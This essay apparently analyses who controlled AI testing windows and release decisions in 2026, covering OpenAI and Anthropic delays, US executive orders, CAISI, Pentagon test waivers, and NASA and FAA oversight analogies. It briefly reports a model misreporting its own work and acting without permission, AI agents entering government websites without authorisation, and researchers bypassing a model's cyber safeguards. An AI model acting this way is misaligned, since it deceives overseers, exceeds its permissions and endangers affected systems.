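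Employees have spoken more freely about the general pace of AI development than about particular tests. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and compared a coming surge in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He could do so under his own name without revealing anything confidential. A tester who said that a model got four days of testing when it needed ten would have to disclose the company's schedule, which may be why accounts of testing time come mostly from unnamed people.

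### When OpenAI waited

In July 2025, a week before the expected release of OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in years, Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He announced the delay himself, explaining that nobody can take back a model's files once they are public (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). The models came out on 5 August, a little over three weeks later. Rivals were meanwhile releasing strong open models, so waiting had a competitive downside. This is a case of an overseer lengthening a test, as the formula recommends for such a product.

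On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations prompted the statement, and that OpenAI expanded its tests and stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, with the critical rating confirmed and stronger protections in place.

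Those 27 days led to a firmer finding and changed the release conditions. In the August statement, OpenAI treated its inability to show that Astra was below the threshold as a reason to wait, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. It helped that OpenAI had already written down the threshold, even though it was rewriting the framework at the time.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, scrapping a release it had planned for October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal's original report, gives the evidence behind the researchers' concerns in an interview with Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems. The model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission,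 sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI withdrew the model, although some reports called this a delay. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. The company turned to making later models safer. The question was whether the faults that testers had found in the time available were serious enough to stop the release, not whether they had enough time to test.

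It is less clear who decided. OpenAI's rules left the choice to Altman or someone he had designated, but Jain explained it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision and said outsiders need a way to determine how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

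The withdrawal was also a fairly easy test of whether safety can outweigh commercial pressure, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The timing also favoured caution. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were about to meet President Trump. This doesn't make the researchers' concerns less real, but the case is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a profitable model had a danger that customers could not see.

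The September training pause was OpenAI's second in three months. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the earlier one. Both pauses were responses to incidents, so they show that the company will stop after a failure, which is a lower standard than stopping because testers expect one.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic says its own delay had no such trigger. In August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as protecting the model's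 files from theft and improving its alignment. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

Amodei's signed statement, as the person in charge, is strong evidence that the delay took place and weaker evidence about why. He writes that "we" made the decision and does not describe researchers objecting and executives giving way, so this should not be counted as a case of testers winning an argument. The delay also did not extend testing, because the model did not yet exist.

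Outsiders have questioned how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out. Another reader thought a sham pause unlikely because an employee would probably expose it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do serious harm.

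Amodei considers a six-week pause very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a rival while the field as a whole hardly slows. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods during the pause.

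Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rates a smaller promise in the same essay more highly. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. The rule also gives testers two weeks with a new model before it can help build the next one. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely.

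Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already objected to leaving such choices to each company. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down, and that companies should use the extra time to install serious controls. His objection applies to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays, since executives can cancel the extra weeks they granted.

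## Government documents on AI testing in the United States

The steady pacing Adler wants would need a rule that executives could not cancel, and some US officials tried to write one in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets AI developers give federal agencies up to 30 days with their most capable models before sharing them more widely. A draft that Trump had planned to sign twelve days earlier allowed up to 90 days.

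### From 90 days to 30

The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model, announced in April, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Srivastava, citing another news report, wrote for Reuters that companies could share their models up to 90 days before launch.

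The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that senior officials had approved the draft and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed to it. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) says technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing when Trump called it off. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and mentioned the threat from China.

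David Sacks seems to have done the most to change the draft. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI czar until March and still advised him from outside the White House. He told Trump that the industry feared the draft would harm innovation and competitiveness. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also mentions reported calls from other technology leaders.

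Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* relies on unnamed sources for what happened next. They said Sacks secured the 30-day limit and voluntary participation, while others tried to make testing mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing. Industry leaders had reportedly wanted a 14-day window. The 30-day limit is about twice that and a third of what the draft allowed.

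The accounts conflict on whether the draft made the review mandatory. The Record describes its 90 days as mandated, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a voluntary review that shrank from 90 days to 30. Srivastava's wording also suggests companies would have had a choice. If so, the people who wanted compulsory testing had not got it into the May draft either.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ends the 30-day period when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Most descriptions of the text say the period ends at public release. If those partners have the model for three weeks before the public does, federal agencies could see it 51 days before public release. The draft's 90 days apparently ran up to the public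 launch, so the cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks.

The order's 30 days is a maximum, unlike the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice, so a developer that offered two days would still meet its terms. The order also covers only abilities useful for cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground alone. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main codebreaking and signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count.

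The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days. The formula shows how much the best testing window depends on the missing estimates. The table applies the earlier made-up figures to the three proposed windows.

| Window | Chance of missing an existing flaw | Expected loss if releasing it costs 1,000 | Expected loss if releasing it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 64 | 511 |
| 30 days | 22% | 52 | 253 |
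| 90 days | 1% | 91 | 101 |

Someone who puts the harm at 1,000 should prefer 30 days, and should prefer even the industry's 14 days to the draft's 90, but someone who puts it at 10,000 should want all 90. Sacks and the officials behind the draft could therefore have agreed on every technical fact and still wanted different windows.

There seems to be no public record of how much time the government's own testers thought they needed. The officials who approved 90 days may have had an estimate from the NSA or CAISI, or they may have picked a round number. Without such an estimate, the change from 90 days to 30 is a political choice about the length of the window. It can't be called a proven override, because Trump isn't known to have overruled a technical objection. Lobbying a president about a deadline is also ordinary politics, even if the lobbyist's friends stand to gain. A memo showing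 that the testers had asked for 90 days and explained why would change that judgment.

Reactions to the order mostly concerned its voluntary status. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a common-sense way to balance innovation and security. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the idea of testing models before release but pointed out that Trump had cancelled a similar arrangement on his first day in office. Representative Don Beyer, also a Virginia Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

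The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Losses like these probably reduce the rate at which tests find problems.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

Trump's order does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that already had agreements to test these models. Trump told the agencies in charge to consult the director of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had lost one director by the time of the order.

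Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, in April, four days after he took over. The article attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Tom's Hardware also reports that Burns was pushed out after four days.

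The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

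The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, and Commerce's does not explain why the direction changed. Both could be true if the White House objected to Burns and the department then picked someone else. Either way, he had no time to produce a test result, so his removal is not evidence that officials punished a finding. It does show that they were willing to replace the head of a technical team abruptly, which his successors presumably noticed.

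The department announced CAISI's latest testing agreements on 5 May. Later that month, it removed without explanation the section of its website that described them, but two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing went on as before.

The third change concerned publication. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The instruction is not public, and its scope is unclear. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

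Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited that assessment in an August letter to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. In the letter, posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna complained that officials had blocked CAISI's reports and, more narrowly, that CAISI no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials may have made an exception for Kimi K3 because they were happy to publicise a Chinese model's faults, or the pause may never have been complete.

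Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, the department had announced him as "the next Director" without mentioning an end date. Nobody has given a public reason for his departure. In his letter, Khanna calls it a resignation in one place and a White House ouster in another, so the letter does not settle why Fall left.

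In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. That day, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the office under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that White House officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

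CAISI could use more funding. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts this year's figure at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also notes that the published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That may reflect CAISI's small staff, or an agreement to keep its results private.

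Together, these events make it harder to detect an attempt to change a test result, though none of them is a documented attempt to do so. If CAISI publishes no assessment of a model, outsiders can't tell whether its testers found no problems, found a problem that the company fixed, or objected and were overruled.

### The case for secrecy

There are serious reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system could serve as instructions for attackers, especially if the flaw hasn't been fixed. If developers see the exact test questions, they can train a model to do well or badly on them, which makes the test useless. Results can also reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies already know about. The order classifies the cyber tests but doesn't state these reasons.

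Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted much of this case in a letter to two White House officials, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and warned that adversaries might steal the technology or tamper with its data. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on them and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI's earlier work gives his request some support. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of research and tests by CAISI and its British counterpart.

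The security argument for secrecy applies mainly to test methods and unrepaired flaws. It is much weaker for the number of days testers had, the kinds of test they left out, and whether they asked for more time. An attacker would learn little from those facts, and the public could use them to tell whether testers faced an ordinary deadline or political overseers overruled them.

### Thirty days to put a model to use

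On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department. In it he told the department's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A supplier's ability to meet that schedule would be a "primary procurement criterion".

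By the time this count starts, the developer has finished its own tests and the public is already using the model. That gives some protection, because users often find faults that testers miss. But most of them use the model for tasks such as writing and programming, while the memo's projects include battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. The 30-day target has no stated exception for such uses. Within those 30 days, the department has to install the model, approve its security and do any military testing.

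In a passage headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth also writes that the department "must eliminate blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The phrase about "other policies" implies that he regards the listed items themselves as obstacles. Read literally, though, the sentence calls for removing whatever gets in the way of testing, which could mean adding testers or improving equipment.

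A speech by Hegseth, quoted by Air University, is also ambiguous. He promised to treat barriers to testing and contracting as operational risks and added that "we are blowing up these barriers". This could mean making tests easier to run or requiring fewer of them. The second seems more likely, partly because he had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons test office.

Hegseth's most important instruction created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law and send other disputes up for immediate resolution. The board can therefore waive a department rule that a model must pass a certain test before soldiers use it, but not an act of Congress. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, notes that both congressional armed services committees included provisions on AI governance and model assessment in their versions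 of the 2026 defence bill. Even if Congress requires an assessment by law, the board could presumably shorten it if the law leaves the details to the department.

Hegseth's reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. In terms of the testing formula, he is claiming that each day of delay does great harm. This is a value judgment that a defence secretary is entitled to make, and he makes it openly. It has some merit in war, where troops with outdated software may die because of the delay. Newer models may also be more reliable than the ones they replace, in which case waiting would increase both the risks he describes.

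Hegseth's argument is weak, though, when applied to a particular model. He settles the balance of risks for every model before testers have examined it, and gives no estimate of either risk. An unreliable program wastes some time if it summarises documents, but could kill civilians or the department's own soldiers if it helps choose targets. Delay also does less harm if the older model works nearly as well. A commander who knew that a new model was slightly better at planning but twice as likely to misidentify a target would have good reason to wait a month.

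The reporting rules also favor speed. The digital office must measure how quickly projects deploy AI and rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. Officials who refuse the office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The memo doesn't require a similar justification for waivers or a count of failures or skipped tests, so managers will have good figures on delays but may have none on premature releases.

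The memo proves that the instruction exists and who gave it, but not whether the board has waived any tests or whether any Pentagon tester objected. If no tester objected, the instruction is a general acceptance of risk rather than an override. It also seemed inconsistent with a framework that the White House's cyber office was developing in May, which would have required the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them.

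### Models that the government delayed

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly launched Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, the Trump administration had signed an order that ruled out any new licensing power. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and Fortune (2026) reported that these covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

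Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government did not publish its evidence. The action followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It also quotes an anonymous White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

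Anthropic disputed the technical case the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which someone asked Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The model had identified a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the British institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way to defeat them.

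Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem. But anyone with access to the demonstration could check the company's comparison with GPT-5.5, and the government has not published a reply. The technical finding, that a user could get round one of Fable's safeguards, does seem to have been real. The dispute was about whether it mattered enough to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model, since no company's safeguards resist every attack.

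The government's own testers apparently had little influence on the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Lutnick, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent dealt with Amazon when it raised its concerns, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

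Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on American reports, Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. The shutdown may have made the models somewhat safer if Anthropic made real improvements, but it was mostly a needless delay if Lutnick accepted a plan that differed little from the existing safeguards. Comparing Fable's defences on 12 June and 1 July would help show which happened, but no such comparison is public.

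On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The administration approved a wider launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the staged release delayed public access by at least 12 days.

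No published test result explains this delay either, and CAISI played only a minor part in it. A staged release can make sense even without an alarming finding. If a model is good at finding software flaws, banks and hospitals can use it to repair their systems before criminals get it. The June order had proposed early access for trusted partners for much the same reason. But outsiders don't know whether anyone used the 12 days to make repairs, run more tests, or simply wait for permission.

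Legal critics see both delays as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that Trump took control of AI releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. It concedes that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. OpenAI agreed to its delay, but only after the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, which is reason to doubt how voluntary the agreement was. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the GPT-5.6 case as evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

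The institute also finds a stark contradiction with the June order's clause against licensing. This is a reasonable policy objection, but the clause is legally narrower than it sounds. It provides only that one section of the order does not authorise compulsory licences, and it doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under export law. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not stop a delay by citing the clause. A court would have to decide whether export law covers a commercial chatbot's customers in the United States, some of whom are foreign nationals.

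Foreign testers may face a less visible form of delay. In September US officials reportedly asked AI companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. The reason could be security, since the government might want to know about a dangerous ability before sharing it even with an ally. There is no obvious technical reason, because the two countries' testers had worked on the same systems together in 2025 and again on Kimi K3. If the British have to wait and the release date stays the same, they lose as much testing time as the Americans take. That would take time from the British team, which has recently found more than the American one, judging by the companies' own safety reports.

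### The framework outside testers cannot read

The voluntary testing framework that Trump requested in the June order could answer many of these questions. On 3 August, two days after the order's 60-day deadline, the White House announced that the framework was final. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the text, the measures they would use or the starting date. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to an article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

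The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

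Official papers currently show that Trump signed a 30-day limit, that the NSA's director decides which models count, and that Hegseth's board can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules. Outsiders do not know how many days any model spent with federal testers under the framework, what the testers found, or what they advised before Sacks argued for 30 days and Lutnick lifted the controls. Records of this may exist and be properly classified, or the advice may have been given in a meeting where nobody took minutes.

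Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removals of CAISI's leaders, the missing web page and the halt to publication. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. In September Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and six of them have since agreed to hire outside auditors.

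## Rules that protect testers' judgment

How freely testers can report bad news depends on who can fire them, who pays them, who receives their report and whether they can block a release. An outside auditor, for example, has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it next year. Written rules usually cover these points. It is harder to learn what happened when someone in a hurry challenged the rules, but American agencies have worked under such arrangements for decades.

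### A test office written into law

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work for ordinary troops in realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties because the Army's survival tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle had been unrealistic.

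Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take a concern to the defence secretary without anyone's approval.

Operational testing of a major weapon cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The manufacturer's employees may not help run the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. The director then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary may attach comments, but Congress must receive the report exactly as the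 director wrote it. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision to move beyond low-rate production until the secretary and the congressional defence committees have received the report.

The director therefore controls the finding but has no veto over production. Even a report that a weapon is useless satisfies the law, and the secretary could order full production the next day. But Congress would already have the finding, so the secretary would be overriding it openly.

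The law has two weaknesses. The Pentagon can send a weapon into use before the full-production decision, and the director then only has to report as soon as practicable. Each programme also pays for its own tests, so its managers have a reason to want fewer of them. Still, CAISI has no basis in statute and has none of the law's protections.

### Thirty posts for 173 programmes

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the office seven days to notify everyone who would lose a post and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He told the office to keep performing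 its legal duties.

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. An appendix to its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to four, then to five. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126 posts, citing a different page of the same report. On either count, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian posts. The partial recovery suggests that 30 was too few.

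The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that employees told GAO some programmes had been cancelled or merged, while the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. According to POGO, the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's new standard rifle, even though an earlier rifle's failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

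The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the cuts there were about three programmes for each civilian post. With 173 programmes and 30 posts there were nearly six, and with 45 posts there were still almost four.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed it. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the office had less capacity to oversee tests.

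These employees would benefit from a larger office, and GAO reports a higher risk but no weapon that failed because of the cuts. Still, the staffing figures do not depend on anyone's opinion, and an engineer probably cannot judge an unfamiliar weapon as well as a specialist could.

The staff also worried that the armed services might use a fast-track buying route to skip some tests. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch fast-track programmes more closely, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

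The office is still legally required to report before full production, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement because an act of Congress imposes it. The office also produced its annual report for 2025. But requiring a report does not ensure that enough qualified people work on it. In the testing formula, the cut lowered the finding rate but did not change the time allowed for testing.

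Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the director to do the job. That helps, although the secretary who made the cuts also decides how much to request.

By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its annual reports off its public website. A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a real concern, since facts that are harmless separately can be useful to an adversary when combined. But the old reports had been public for years, and POGO found that anyone with the addresses could still open them on the same website on 17 August. Removing the links did little to stop a foreign intelligence service and made the reports harder for voters to find.

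### NASA's separate line of engineers

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule control NASA's technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA eventually set up three "technical authorities", for engineering, safety and health. They are funded separately from the projects they check, and they report through their own chiefs. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which can go up the chain as far as the agency's administrator.

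The arrangement had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the shuttle but thought the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. For that reason, the two officials did not appeal. Discovery flew safely in July, which doesn't prove Griffin was right. But he knew of the objection and took responsibility in public, which nobody did the night before Challenger's launch.

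A harder test came in June 2024, when five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the space station with two astronauts aboard. The capsule could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in it.

NASA explained before the 24 August meeting that formal dissents go to an agency-level review. At that meeting, the review polled each organisation, including the three technical authorities, and all of them favoured bringing Starliner back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA*. Bill Nelson, then the administrator, said politics had played no part. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, called the decision close and told SpaceNews that "with more time we might have gotten a lot smarter".

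Starliner landed safely without its crew in September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. Instead, their planned eight-day flight lasted until the following March. That does not make the decision to keep them in orbit a mistake, because another thruster failed on the way down and left one control axis without a backup, and a crew would have died if the remaining thruster had failed too.

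The result looked like a success for the dissent process until February 2026, when NASA published an investigation based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes its findings. Technical teams said they had too little time to analyse the data. Managers and Boeing staff presented results so optimistically that some listeners thought they were lobbying, and one person compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some people felt that NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted.

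A year before, the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) had called overt reprisal for a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA. Both accounts could be right, because a manager can make objecting miserable without demoting anyone, and a rule against retaliation does not cover that. The formal poll may have mattered more than such a rule, because each organisation had to state its position. On a conference call the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, a manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

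The technical authorities also did not stop the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the cause, and the investigators concluded that this understated the danger. One root cause they identified was the programme's wish to have two companies flying astronauts, which made managers more willing to accept risk. Separate engineers can only judge a risk as it is described to them, and in this case the description was wrong.

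NASA's technical staff are now under strain too. According to NASA, the panel's latest report lists technical authority and workforce among the agency's main challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts are shrinking NASA's staff towards its lowest level since 1960. As at the Pentagon, testers have kept more of their formal powers than of their staff.

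### Boeing's protected delegates

Unlike NASA engineers, who work for the agency that makes the decision, the Boeing employees who check aircraft for the FAA work for the company whose aircraft they might reject. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept this arrangement but tried to protect these employees.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with these employees' work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment and threats meant to influence a finding. It also includes giving employees other duties that conflict with their checks, which some had complained about in Boeing's 2016 survey. The FAA can fine violators. The law also requires the agency to approve new delegates and gives them FAA advisers they can talk to directly.

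Congress also ordered an expert review of the system, and the panel reported in February 2024. It agreed that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by moving the delegates under different managers. But the company, which wanted its aircraft delivered, could still retaliate through the delegates' pay and layoff rankings, so a ban on threats gave them limited protection.

The FAA has invoked the ban at least once. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, most of them quality-control failures. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off on a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the delegate had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

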